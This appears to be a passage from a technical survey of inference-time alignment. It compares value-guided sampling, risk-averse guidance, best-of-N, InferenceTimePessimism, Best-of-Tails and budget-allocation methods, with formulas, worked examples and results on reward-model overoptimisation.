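On the letter task with trained values, VGB had a lower KL divergence from the ideal model than stepwise sampling, and its advantage increased with length. In another synthetic task, the value was hard to learn at many positions but easy to learn a little later. VGB found a correct output in less time on this task, and its advantage again increased.

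One test of VGB used a small language model trained on balanced bracket strings of length 32, in which square brackets were four times as common as round ones. The task was to complete strings that began with 16 round brackets. The value function was trained on 10,000 of the model's own completions. None of the many settings tested for blockwise best-of-N and blockwise rejection sampling beat VGB on both accuracy and variety.

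The gains were smaller on ordinary code. When a language model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB's distribution of test-case lengths had an error of 70 relative to the target, against 92 for stepwise sampling. The proportion of distinct test cases was almost the same, at 0.374 and 0.370. When the same model had to write 32 tokens of English without the letter e, VGB's text got higher coherence ratings from another language model. These benefits mostly required more computation. The outputs were short, so the experiments offer little evidence about answers of thousands of tokens, where compounding should matter most.

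### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Liang and Yu, whose October 2026 results on learning soft values appeared in the previous section, change the objective. They combine the average cost, which is minus the reward, with the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 20 per cent. The second average is called conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. They keep the KL penalty for departing from the base model.

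The tail average depends on the whole output distribution, so no fixed reward can express it. Liang and Yu get around this with a threshold η. If the objective uses only the worst 20 per cent, the adjusted cost of an output with cost c is

η + max(c − η, 0)/0.2

For any fixed η, this is an ordinary alignment problem, and existing stepwise and particle samplers can solve it with adjusted soft values. The user then only has to find the best η.

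In the running example, the ordinary ideal model fails 40 per cent of the time, so the worst fifth of its answers earn no reward. With the best threshold, the penalty for a bad answer is 5 more than for a good one, so the new target almost always gives a good answer. Its objective after the KL penalty is 0.08, compared with 0 for the base model. Thresholds between these two solutions give a lower objective than either, such as −0.38 at a threshold corresponding to a reward of 0.1.

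A search can therefore settle on the wrong solution. Liang and Yu's method compares two points in an interval, discards a third of it, and repeats, which is reliable only if the objective has a single low point. They add a penalty (κ/2)(η − η_c)² for moving away from a chosen centre η_c, and prove that a large enough κ guarantees a single low point. In their synthetic experiment, the general condition is κ > 6.25, but they used 0.02 and found nearly the same tail results for any κ from 0 to 0.2. In the running example, κ would have to exceed 31. Moving the threshold 1 away from the centre would then add more than 15 to the penalty, so the choice of centre would largely determine the answer.

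When the condition holds, halving the threshold error takes about 16 times as many base-model outputs, although the search can reuse one batch for every threshold it tries. The final error bound is the sum of a term for value errors and a term for the threshold error. With α = 0.2 and the worst 20 per cent as the objective, a threshold error of 0.01 adds 0.06 to the total variation distance, regardless of length. The proof assumes exact draws from every tilted step, so it does not cover practical samplers, which use finite numbers of candidates or particles. Liang and Yu leave that case to future work.

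The method was tested with a sampler that draws several candidates at each step and picks one according to its estimated value. On synthetic data with occasional very high costs, the metric was the number of outputs whose cost exceeded the 80th percentile of the base model's costs.

| Sampler | Mean cost | Average cost of the worst 20% | Outputs above the percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 2.37 | 8.38 | 19.4% |
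| Ordinary guidance | 0.71 | 1.34 | 2.0% |
| Risk-averse guidance | 0.59 | 1.02 | none observed |

With the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the prompt "cat", risk-averse guidance raised the average compressibility reward of the worst fifth of outputs from −89.7 to −78.4. The corresponding average for an aesthetic score rose only from 5.52 to 5.53. The mean improved in all three tests, even though ordinary guidance targets the mean. One likely reason is that the adjusted cost penalises bad outputs up to five times as strongly, so the same α produces a stronger tilt. When Liang and Yu varied α on the synthetic data, risk-averse guidance still gave a better trade-off between tail costs and likelihood under the base model.

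### What the guarantees assume

The main theorems in all four papers assume an exact reward for finished outputs but make different assumptions about the estimates for unfinished ones. The table omits constants and logarithmic factors, and δ is the permitted total variation distance.

| Source | Condition on the value estimates | Other main condition | Cost in length T and accuracy δ |
|---|---|---|---|
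| Zhu and Lu, particles | Bellman error of order 1/T at every partial output | Estimated weight changes by at most a factor L per step | T²/δ steps |
| Golowich and colleagues, particles | Bounded chi-squared divergence at each length | Ideal step probability at most C times the base model's | T³/δ² steps |
| *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, backtracking | Within a constant factor everywhere | Enough draws or probabilities to choose each move | T³ · log(1/δ) moves, or T² with longer waits at leaves |
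| Liang and Yu, stepwise guidance | Small root-mean-square error, learned with a correctly specified linear model | Bounded costs and exact draws from tilted steps | T/δ² training outputs for the value estimates; no count of sampling steps |

Zhu and Lu's exponential lower bound is compatible with the polynomial running time of VGB, which tolerates a constant error, because the two results concern different errors. A Bellman error of ε at each step allows the estimate to drift from the exact weight by a factor of up to (1 + ε)^T, and VGB's assumption rules out such drift. If the Bellman error is of order 1/T, the drift stays within a constant factor, so VGB's condition holds. However, bounded drift does not imply a Bellman error of order 1/T. In the letter example, the estimates never drift by more than 10 per cent, yet their Bellman error is 0.05 at any length.

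These errors are difficult to measure for a real model. Even in the prompt-switching task, where exact weights were available, Golowich and colleagues found the chi-squared divergence too noisy to estimate and used KL divergence instead. In their controlled tests, the chi-squared values were far larger than the number of particles, so the theorem guaranteed nothing, although the particles still improved the samples.

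## When the reward model is wrong

The guarantees so far assume that the score of a finished output is its true reward. A proof checker or a unit test can come close to meeting this assumption, but a reward model trained on human judgements sometimes gives a bad answer a high score. A sampler that follows its target more closely also reproduces these mistakes more closely. In this section, a query is again one complete output.

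Suppose the reward model in the running example makes one kind of mistake and gives a score of 1.5 to a bad answer that appears once in every 1,000 base-model outputs, perhaps because it presents a wrong result in a polished proof. Good answers are still one in 100 and score 1, and all other answers score 0. At α = 0.2, the exponential tilt multiplies the weight of a good answer by 148 and that of an overrated one by e^7.5, or about 1,808. The target distribution then gives a good answer only 35 per cent of the time, an overrated one 42 per cent of the time, and an ordinary bad one otherwise. Exact rejection sampling takes 422 draws on average to reach this target. When the scores were right, it took 60 draws and gave a good answer 60 per cent of the time.

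Changing the temperature doesn't help, because no α gives a success rate much above 35 per cent. A larger α leaves in more of the ordinary bad answers, and a smaller one gives even more weight to the overrated answers.

| Draws | Best-of-N success rate | Soft best-of-N success rate (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.43 | 0.32 |
| 240 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

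Best-of-N does best with about 240 draws. With fewer, many batches lack a good answer. With more, nearly every batch has one, and further draws mainly add chances of finding an overrated answer, which best-of-N always selects. Small batches rarely contain an overrated answer under soft best-of-N either, but it declines because larger batches bring it closer to a target that favours overrated answers. In both cases, the reward model's average score keeps rising while the true reward falls, which is called overoptimisation.

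### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward, and compared its score with the score that the sampler or training algorithm was optimising. As the output distribution moved away from the base model, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* summarises the early rise as roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence.

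Gao and colleagues found that the coefficients of these curves changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the attainable gold score. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-N both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. A KL penalty during reinforcement learning increased the reward-model score at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Larger base models started with higher gold scores and gained less, but their gold scores peaked at a similar divergence.

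Curves like these describe particular models, so to choose a budget for a new model, a user would need to know how the peak depends on the reward model's quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that the peak must depend on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model, which the original law leaves out.

### Reward error and coverage

Huang and colleagues derive bounds for a single prompt from two quantities. The reward error ε is the root-mean-square difference between the score r̂ and the true reward r, measured on base-model outputs:

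ε² = E_p₀[(r̂(x) − r(x))²]

In the example it is √(0.001 × 1.5²), or 0.047. The value is small because the base model rarely produces an overrated answer, but a sampler can make such answers far more common.

Coverage describes how much probability the base model already gives to the outputs of a good comparison policy π. The average coverage coefficient is

C(π) = E_π[π(x)/p₀(x)]

and the uniform coefficient C∞ is the largest value of the same ratio. Higher coefficients mean worse coverage. A policy that draws evenly from the best quarter of the base model's outputs has a coefficient of 4 on both measures. But suppose a policy matches the base model except that, once in 1,000 times, it gives an output that the base model gives once in a million. Its average coefficient is only about 2, while its uniform coefficient is 1,000.

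The average coefficient limits how much a policy can amplify the reward error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

E_π|r̂(x) − r(x)| ≤ √C(π) · ε

A policy with a coefficient of 100 can therefore have ten times the base model's error when it concentrates on the outputs whose scores are most wrong.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. For any algorithm and any coefficient C of at least 16 that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues construct a problem in which the regret is at least √C · ε/4. A group of outputs with base probability 1/C can have errors as large as √C · ε without exceeding the permitted average. If the affected outputs can't be identified from the scores, no selection rule can avoid the loss, even with unlimited queries, because they only return more of the same scores.

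### Two opposing terms for best-of-N

For rewards between 0 and R, and ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-N by

R · C/N + √N · ε

The first term accounts for the risk that a batch contains nothing as good as the comparison policy's outputs, and it shrinks as N grows. The second term comes from reward error. Best-of-N makes an output at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, so its own coverage coefficient is at most N, and the inequality above limits the average error to √N · ε.

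Suppose C = 4, ε = 0.01 and R = 1. Huang and colleagues choose N to make the two terms equal, which happens at about 54 draws and gives a bound of about 0.15. The exact minimum is 0.14, at 86 draws, but the difference means little because the bound omits constants. At 1,000 draws, the first term is nearly zero but the second is 0.32. The attainable limit, √C · ε, is about 0.02.

Huang and colleagues also construct hard cases for best-of-N, because a loose upper bound would not prove that it performs badly. In one, the regret grows in proportion to √N · ε. They show too that for every N there is a problem with good average coverage where the regret is at least of order ε^(2/3), which is larger than ε when the error is small. Better reward models therefore help best-of-N less than they could. Halving ε halves the attainable limit but reduces the best bound for best-of-N by only 37 per cent.

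Best-of-N does much better when the uniform coefficient is small. The first term then becomes R · exp(−N/C∞), which shrinks much faster. If C∞ is also 4 in the numerical example, 22 draws give a bound of about 0.05. The two coefficients are equal when answers are either right or wrong and the comparison policy draws from the right ones in proportion to their base probabilities. The theory therefore predicts that best-of-N will be close to optimal on many maths benchmarks if the user chooses N well.

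### InferenceTimePessimism

Huang and colleagues propose InferenceTimePessimism, an algorithm in which N is only the budget and a second parameter, β, sets the degree of caution.

The algorithm replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty and aims for the distribution q that maximises

E_q[r̂(x)] − (β/2) · (C(q) − 1)

Here C(q) is the average coverage coefficient of the output distribution itself. Since this coefficient limits how much q can amplify the reward error, the penalty is largest where the scores are least trustworthy. The solution is

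q(x) = p₀(x) · max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

where the threshold λ makes the probabilities sum to one. Outputs that score below λ disappear, and above it the weight increases linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

The base model's full distribution is unknown, so the algorithm estimates λ from samples.

1. Draw N outputs and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max(0, (r̂ − λ)/β) averages 1 over these outputs. After sorting the scores, one pass through the list is enough.
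3. Draw another N outputs and accept each with probability max(0, r̂ − λ)/(R − λ). Return the first accepted output, or one additional draw if none passes.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used the same N outputs for both estimating λ and rejection sampling, which halves the number of draws.

In the example with overrated answers, a policy that always answers well has C = 100. The recommended β = ε/√C is then 0.0047, and the exact threshold is 0.61. The target gives a good answer 81 per cent of the time and an overrated one 19 per cent of the time. An overrated answer has 2.3 times the weight of a good one, compared with 12 times under the exponential tilt at α = 0.2. Once λ is known, rejection sampling takes 187 draws on average. This is fewer than half as many as for the KL target, and the success rate is more than twice as high.

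The linear weights also explain why strong selection takes fewer draws. The largest ratio of target to base probability is (R − λ)/β, so the number of draws grows roughly like R/β. An exponential tilt can have ratios as large as exp(R/α). With R = 1 and a parameter of 0.05, that is about 20 draws compared with as many as 485 million. The same parameter value doesn't give the same strength of selection under the two penalties, and a KL target often needs far fewer draws than its maximum, as in the running example. But if high scores are very rare, strengthening selection can increase the number of draws exponentially for a KL target, which can't happen for a chi-squared target.

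### Why extra queries cannot break the guarantee

Once N exceeds roughly R/β, InferenceTimePessimism has a regret bound, again up to constants, of

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β

The second term is the reward lost to excessive caution, and the third is the damage from reward error when β is too small. With C = 4 and ε = 0.01, the best β is 0.005. Each of the three terms is then 0.02, so the bound has the same order as the attainable limit. Achieving this bound takes roughly 200 draws, and the corresponding bound for best-of-N with 200 draws is 0.16.

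N does not appear in the bound. Additional draws improve the estimate of λ and make it less likely that the algorithm has to return an unselected output, while β still limits how far the distribution can move. Huang and colleagues call this property scaling-monotonicity. The true reward can still fall as N grows if a smaller batch did better than the guarantee, but it will not fall below the guarantee.

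The algorithm's budget of order 200 queries isn't wasteful. Huang and colleagues prove that with fewer than about 1/ε queries (100 here), every algorithm has cases where its regret is of order 1/N, even with good coverage. Best-of-N reaches its best regret bound with fewer queries, but that bound is higher than the algorithm's.

Choosing β is harder than choosing the budget because the recommended value depends on C and ε, which the user seldom knows. In the numerical example, a β ten times too large or too small raises the bound to about 0.22, ignoring constants, and more draws cannot correct this. The user has to tune β, preferably on prompts where the true reward is available, but can then make as many queries as the budget allows.

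### Results with weak and strong reward models

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on the GSM8K maths problems, with a budget of 8,192 outputs per problem. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to the base model, for two of the base models they used. The reward models range from OASST, the smallest at 1.4 billion parameters, to ARMO-RM, the largest.

| Reward model | Phi-3-Mini: best-of-N | Phi-3-Mini: InferenceTimePessimism | Mistral-7B: best-of-N | Mistral-7B: InferenceTimePessimism |
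|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.61 | +0.87 | −12.10 | +4.15 |
| GEMMA-RM | +4.10 | +5.61 | +22.46 | +25.41 |
| LLAMA-RM | +12.12 | +12.03 | +58.31 | +57.30 |
| ARMO-RM | +13.12 | +12.44 | +63.69 | +53.19 |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 samples made Phi-3-Mini less accurate than sampling a single response. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this loss, although its gain of 0.87 was smaller than the standard error of 0.94. The two methods performed about equally with the two strongest reward models on Phi-3-Mini. On Mistral-7B with ARMO-RM, best-of-N's gain was more than ten percentage points larger than InferenceTimePessimism's, a difference several times the standard errors.

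The comparison favours InferenceTimePessimism because it uses the best β for each setting, while best-of-N has to use all 8,192 outputs. Huang and colleagues report that best-of-N performs similarly when N is well chosen. They attribute this to the tasks being scored only as right or wrong, a case where their theory predicts no gap between the two algorithms. They expect InferenceTimePessimism to have a larger advantage if the true reward also reflects the quality of each proof, but they did not test this. The experiments therefore give more support for using InferenceTimePessimism to protect against a badly chosen N than for using it to improve accuracy.

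### When only comparisons matter

Sriraman and Block object to measuring reward error by ε, because ε depends on the scale of the scores and best-of-N does not. They instead use the pairwise error, which is the average disagreement between the reward model and the true reward in ranking two base-model outputs. A reversed preference counts as a full disagreement, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as half. In the example, this error is about 0.001, because a pair of base-model outputs rarely includes an overrated answer.

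To prevent overoptimisation at large N, Sriraman and Block penalise any probability that a policy gives an output beyond M times its base probability. They prove that this method matches the win-rate guarantee of a well-tuned best-of-N and does not deteriorate as N grows. To see why such a limit works, suppose that no output may become more than 91 times as likely as under the base model. The highest-scoring distribution then consists of the top 1/91 of base-model outputs, of which 91 per cent are good and 9 per cent are overrated. Extra draws cannot raise the share of overrated outputs above that 9 per cent.

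Sriraman and Block also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can be arbitrarily worse than their variant when judged by win rate, because it depends on the size of the scores. If the overrated answers scored 150 instead of 1.5, InferenceTimePessimism with the same β would return only overrated answers, while best-of-N would behave exactly as before.

A small pairwise error can still come with a large loss in expected true reward, so this is consistent with the earlier result. The choice between the two error measures, like the choice between win rate and mean reward, depends on whether the size of a score is meaningful.

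Human comparisons may not fit a single ranking, since people can prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) handles such cases with Best-of-Nash, which draws N outputs, estimates how often each would be preferred to each of the others, and samples one from the mixture that does best against its strongest opponent. This mixture's distance from a true equilibrium is guaranteed to be at most a constant times the preference model's error times a coverage coefficient, so better coverage still helps when there are no scores.

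### Softening or capping the scores

Soft best-of-N, which picks among the drawn outputs at random with weights exp(r̂/α), can also limit the damage from overrated answers. Aminian and colleagues bound its regret against the policy that maximises the true reward. Their bound is the sum of three terms:

- √ε_α · (√C_r̂ + √C_r), for reward error;
- 2R · √(½ · log(1 + (C_r̂ − 1)/N)), for the finite batch;
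- α · log C_r, for softening the choice.

C_r̂ is 1 divided by the base probability of the outputs with the highest score, and C_r is 1 divided by the base probability of those with the highest true reward. In the example, C_r̂ is 1,000 and C_r is 100. ε_α is an average of the squared error that gives more weight to large errors as α decreases. For best-of-N, which corresponds to α approaching zero, ε_α becomes the largest squared error on any output.

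Softening therefore reduces the first term but adds the third. Aminian and colleagues derive a condition under which softening has a smaller upper bound on regret than best-of-N, and show that best-of-N has the smaller bound when the reward model is exact. But a smaller upper bound does not prove lower regret. In the example, the first term for best-of-N is 62, although regret cannot exceed 1, so the user cannot use the theory to choose between the methods.

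Unlike the bound of Huang and colleagues, this bound does not grow with N, because it allows for the largest error from the beginning. In the results at the start of this section, soft best-of-N still succeeds 35 per cent of the time at 10,000 draws, while best-of-N almost never does. At 240 draws, however, soft best-of-N's success rate is 27 percentage points lower than best-of-N's.

Aminian and colleagues had OLMo 2, a language model with one billion parameters, answer prompts designed to test safety, and used another language model to judge the responses. With a weak reward model, quality declined at large N, and softening reduced the decline. The same decline did not appear with a stronger reward model. These results fit the theory, but they cover only one generator and one set of prompts.

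A more direct remedy is to cap the scores. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tests this with ARGS, a method that adds a reward to each possible next token during generation. When the reward had little influence, no overoptimisation appeared. When it had more influence, the average reward increased, but the share of comparisons that GPT-4 judged as wins or ties fell below 40 per cent. A sufficiently tight cap on the reward per token prevented this drop.

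In the running example, capping scores at 1 would give overrated answers the same score as good ones. The exponential tilt at α = 0.2 would then succeed 57 per cent of the time instead of 35. Best-of-N would approach 91 per cent as N grew, because good answers are ten times as common as overrated ones and ties are broken at random. A cap only changes scores above it, so it would not help if the overrated answers already scored exactly 1.

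### Best-of-Tails

The right amount of caution can differ between prompts. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) adjust it according to how the scores are distributed near their maximum. They rescale scores to run from 0 to 1 and assume that the probability of a score within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). Scores near the top are very rare when the tail index κ is small and common when it is large, which they call a heavy tail.

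Their analysis compares the expected gain in score with the amplification of reward error. For small κ, strong exponential weights help to pick out the few high-scoring outputs. For large κ, these weights add more error than they gain, so linear weights are better. The method moves between the two with weights of

[1 + (a − 1) · r̂/τ]^(1/(a − 1))

where τ sets the strength and a lies between 1 and 2. As a approaches 1, the formula becomes exp(r̂/τ), as in soft best-of-N. At a = 2 it is linear in the score.

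For each prompt, the user draws N outputs and estimates κ from roughly the √N highest scores with the standard Hill estimator. The estimator measures the gap between the maximum and the next score below this group, divides it by each top score's own gap to the maximum, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The method then sets a = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median estimate across prompts, so a prompt with the median κ gets a = 1.5. The estimate needs no extra queries because it uses scores the sampler already needs.

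Hsu and colleagues tested the method on maths, multiple-choice questions and human-preference tasks, with up to 1,024 outputs per prompt. With best-of-N and soft best-of-N, true reward often peaked and then fell. InferenceTimePessimism was stable but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than InferenceTimePessimism, without the later decline. On the preference task, the estimated tail index varied widely across 500 prompts, which supports choosing the weights separately for each prompt.

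The comparison is harder to interpret because the formula that Hsu and colleagues give for InferenceTimePessimism leaves out the threshold λ. At a = 2, their own weights also lack it, so an output with a score of 1 can never have more than twice the weight of one with a score of 0.5. With the threshold, the lower-scoring output could get zero weight. If the experiments follow the published formula, the missing threshold may explain part of the early plateau.

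Another, more basic limitation is that the tail index depends only on the reward model's scores, so it can estimate how much damage wrong scores might do but not whether they are wrong. If two reward models produce identical score distributions, the method treats them alike, even if one puts good answers at the top and the other puts bad ones there. Hsu and colleagues also note that the estimate is noisy with fewer than 50 outputs and that several separate clusters of scores can make it misleading.

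### Using the base model's own confidence

A small set of answers with known true rewards can show whether the scores are reliable. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use such a set to decide how much to trust the reward model and how much to trust the base model. Their target distribution is proportional to

p₀(x)^a · exp(b · r̂(x))

where b is the strength of the reward. Raising p₀ to the power a changes the base model's temperature. A value above 1 favours outputs that the base model considers likely, and a = 1 gives the ordinary exponential tilt with b = 1/α.

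The user can sample from this target with soft best-of-N by adding (a − 1) · log p₀(x) to b · r̂(x) before choosing among the samples. This method requires the base model's probabilities and converges to the target at the same rate as ordinary soft best-of-N.

The additional term helps if the reward model tends to overrate outputs that are unlikely under the base model. Suppose each overrated answer in the example is a tenth as likely as each good or ordinary bad answer. With a = 2 and the same reward strength as before, the target's success rate rises from 35 to 56 per cent. If the overrated answers were individually as likely as the others, the term would not affect them.

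Wang and colleagues extend the formula to several models by multiplying their probabilities, each raised to its own power. They call the result a sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, or SLOP. To set the powers, they generate candidate answers to calibration questions, check them against the truth, and adjust the powers by gradient ascent to maximise the average true reward. A power may be negative, in which case a high score from that model counts against an answer.

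The first experiment used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, and an artificial reward model whose accuracy could be controlled. The base model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4 per cent of the time when sampled and 66.1 per cent when it always gave its most likely answer. After calibration on 200 questions, combining the base model with the reward model generally worked better than using either alone. The reward model's weight in the combination fell as its accuracy fell. Below about 40 per cent accuracy, roughly the level of random guessing, the weight became negative, so the reward model's preference for an answer counted as evidence against that answer.

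The second experiment combined four small language models on GSM8K. One model generated up to 200 candidates per question, and the candidates' likelihoods under all four models served as scores, without a separate reward model. Calibration again used 200 questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over batch sizes from 20 to 200. The last column gives the accuracy from always choosing the candidate with the highest combined score instead of sampling.

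| Generator | Single draw | Strongest best-of-N | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Best-of-N with the right scoring rule also achieves most of the improvement over a single draw. When it returns the highest-scoring candidate, SLOP adds 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points for the three weaker generators and nothing for Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest. For Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2-1.5B, calibration gave by far the largest weight to Phi-3.5-mini, so much of their gain probably comes from using a stronger model to score their answers.

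Calibration can detect that a reward model is wrong on average, which the score distribution alone cannot show. However, it needs true rewards for a representative set of prompts. Wang and colleagues also use one set of weights for every prompt, so if the reward model is reliable on algebra but misleading on geometry, the weights have to be a compromise between the two.

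## Dividing a budget among prompts

A user with many prompts and a fixed number of queries must also decide how to divide the queries among the prompts. Best-of-N usually spends the same N on each. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) points out that some prompts need only a few queries while others need more, so a uniform budget can waste queries. In this section, a query is one complete output, or one completion of an opening that the sampler has already fixed.

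The value of another draw depends on the prompt's reward distribution. With rewards of 0 or 1, the nth draw helps only if it succeeds and all n − 1 earlier draws failed. For a prompt with success rate p, the nth draw therefore adds p(1 − p)^(n−1) to the expected number of good answers, counting at most one per prompt.

Suppose a user has 20 draws to divide between two prompts, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.05 per draw. In an even split, the tenth draw on the easy prompt raises the chance of getting a good answer to it by only 0.001, while an eleventh draw on the hard prompt would raise the chance for that prompt by 0.030. The best split is 5 draws for the easy prompt and 15 for the hard one. This raises the expected number of prompts with a good answer from 1.40 to 1.51, and an even split would need 28 draws to do as well.

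Finding this split requires the success rates. If a checker can recognise good answers, the last two rules in the table do better than this split without using those rates, because they stop drawing answers for a prompt once it has a good one.

| Rule | Average draws | Rounds | Expected good answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 draws each | 20 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 5 for the easy prompt, 15 for the hard one | 20 | 1 | 1.51 |
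| 3 draws each, then the other 14 to prompts without a good answer | 18 | up to 2 | 1.56 |
| One draw per round for each prompt without a good answer, up to 20 in total | 14 | 12 on average | 1.60 |

*Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) takes the approach of the last two rows, repeatedly choosing which questions get more computation as answers come in. With a learned reward model, however, no score shows that a prompt is finished, so the user has to estimate how much another draw would raise the best score so far.

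Work on this problem grew out of a 2024 finding by Snell, Lee and colleagues that the best way to use inference-time compute depends heavily on a prompt's difficulty. That year, Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to predict how much each prompt would gain from more samples and used its predictions to divide a budget among many prompts. The predictor needs retraining whenever the domain, the base model or the total budget changes.

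### Estimating the gains from a first batch

*AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) avoids the trained predictor by estimating the gains from the prompts' own scores. For K prompts and an average budget of B draws per prompt, it works as follows.

1. Draw d outputs for every prompt and score them.
2. Estimate each prompt's reward distribution by kernel density estimation. To simulate a reward from this estimate, pick one of the d observed rewards at random and add a little Gaussian noise.
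3. Use simulated rewards to predict how far the best score would rise with one more draw, two more, and so on. This takes no queries.
4. Assign the remaining (B − d)·K draws one at a time, always to the prompt with the largest predicted gain, and then generate them all in parallel.

If the estimates are right, step 4 finds the best possible division, because each new draw on a prompt adds no more, on average, than the one before it. A draw adds only the amount by which it beats the prompt's current best score, and that score can only rise.

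The main experiments used batches of five prompts from AlpacaEval, a collection of instructions for chat models, with an average of 120 draws per prompt. Raman and colleagues added up the best score for each prompt, then compared this sum under their allocation with the sum when the same number of draws was split evenly. Across 12 combinations of language model and reward model, the median win rate over 50 batches was between 54 and 62 per cent. The win rate rose with the number of prompts in a batch, since a larger batch offers more chances to move draws to prompts where they help.

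They also claim that the method competes with uniform budgets 20 per cent larger. The claim rests on a "survival time", the sum of the method's chances of at least matching each uniform budget from one draw to 240. Its median was between 148 and 153 draws per prompt, but the measure overstates how well every method does, because a larger budget sometimes loses by chance. For a single prompt, 120 ordinary draws would have a survival time of about 131. The win rates are better evidence for the claim. If rewards have exponential upper tails, a uniform allocation would need about 17 per cent more draws to win 58 per cent of comparisons over five prompts, which is close to the claimed 20 per cent.

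Exploration takes up most of the budget. In these experiments d was 90, so the method could reallocate only a quarter of the draws. A prompt that needed a single draw still got 90. A smaller first batch would free more draws but make the estimates worse. When Raman and colleagues tried values of d between 60 and 80 per cent of the budget, the median win rate hardly changed.

Adaptive allocation helps little with some reward distributions. With a Qwen model and the reward model ArmoRM, most prompts had a long tail of low scores and many scores bunched near the top. Uniform allocation gets close to the maximum on such prompts, and AdaBoN's median win rate on a set of safety prompts was 49 per cent. A simpler rule, which assigned the spare draws in proportion to the standard deviation of each prompt's scores, did no better than uniform allocation even on AlpacaEval. A wide spread may come from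 very bad answers, which are no guide to how good the best ones could be.

The objective is also open to question because it adds up raw scores from different prompts, even though Raman and colleagues acknowledge that reward-model scores are often meaningful only for comparing answers to the same prompt. If a reward model uses a wider range of scores on one prompt, that prompt gets more draws whether or not its answers differ more in quality.

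### Predicting the best of many from a few

A kernel density estimate rarely produces rewards far above the highest one observed, so it is a poor guide to what a thousand further draws would find. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, make this criticism of AdaBoN and model the upper tail instead. (The weakness matters less in AdaBoN's main experiments, where no prompt could go from 90 draws to more than 240.)

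Li and colleagues assume that the top fifth of a prompt's rewards follows a Gaussian curve, while the rest can have any shape. To stay clear of the boundary, they use only the top tenth of the sample. Let a be the mean of these top scores and s their standard deviation. The Gaussian whose own top tenth has the same mean and standard deviation has parameters

σ = s/0.411 and μ = a − 1.755σ

and the predicted best score from N draws is μ + σ · E(N). Here E(N) is the average maximum of N standard Gaussian draws, which is 2.51 for N = 100 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. If the top tenth of a sample has mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.05, then σ is 0.12 and μ is 0.39. The prediction is 0.69 for the best of 100 draws and 0.78 for the best of 1,000.

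As evidence for the assumption, Li and colleagues sampled 5,000 rewards for each of two partial answers to a competition maths problem. The Gaussian curve fitted the top fifth of the rewards almost perfectly, with R² above 0.995 in both cases, and nine further examples looked similar. All the examples came from one small Llama model working on problems from one competition.

When the assumption holds, the prediction error from m samples is at most of order √(log N / m), plus a term that quickly becomes negligible as N grows. Predicting further ahead therefore reduces accuracy only slightly, but halving the error takes four times as many samples.

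The samples in the experiments were small for this purpose. With a total budget of 1,000, the method drew 65 completions for each estimate, so the top tenth contained six or seven scores. With a budget of 100, it drew 20, leaving about two scores for calculating a standard deviation. In the numerical example, a standard deviation 30 per cent too high would raise the prediction for 1,000 draws from 0.78 to 0.83. An allocation rule that picks the highest prediction will tend to pick such overestimates.

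When rewards are only 0 or 1, their distribution has no tail to fit. In the running example, where the success rate is 0.01, a sample of 65 contains no good answer 52 per cent of the time. Both the Gaussian and the kernel estimate would then predict no gain from further draws.

### Moving the budget to promising openings

Li and colleagues propose using tail predictions to divide a budget among prompts, but their experiments apply them within a single prompt, where the budget must similarly be divided among different openings of an answer. Their Scaling-Law Guided search (SLG) generates K openings, draws m completions of each, and predicts the best score each opening could reach with N completions. It then uses the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest prediction and returns the best answer found across all openings.

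The expected best score among several completions is a different criterion from the expected reward or the soft value of a partial output. Suppose completions of one opening have Gaussian rewards with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and completions of another have mean 0.4 and standard deviation 0.2. The first opening has the higher expected best score for up to three draws, and the second does from four draws on. With 1,000 draws, the expected best scores are 0.82 for the first and 1.05 for the second.

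The guarantee compares SLG with an oracle that knows every opening's prospects. Given a budget of M, the oracle looks at M openings, picks the best, and draws M completions of it. With K = N/(2m) openings, rounded down, and m at least of order log N, SLG's expected best score is at least that of an oracle with budget N/(2m), minus a term of order log N/√m. If m grows like the cube of log N, the gap to an oracle with the full budget N shrinks to zero as N grows, under some further conditions. The guarantee is weak at practical budgets. With N = 1,000 and m = 65, the oracle draws only seven completions of the best of seven openings, and SLG may still fall short of it by up to 0.86 times an unknown constant.

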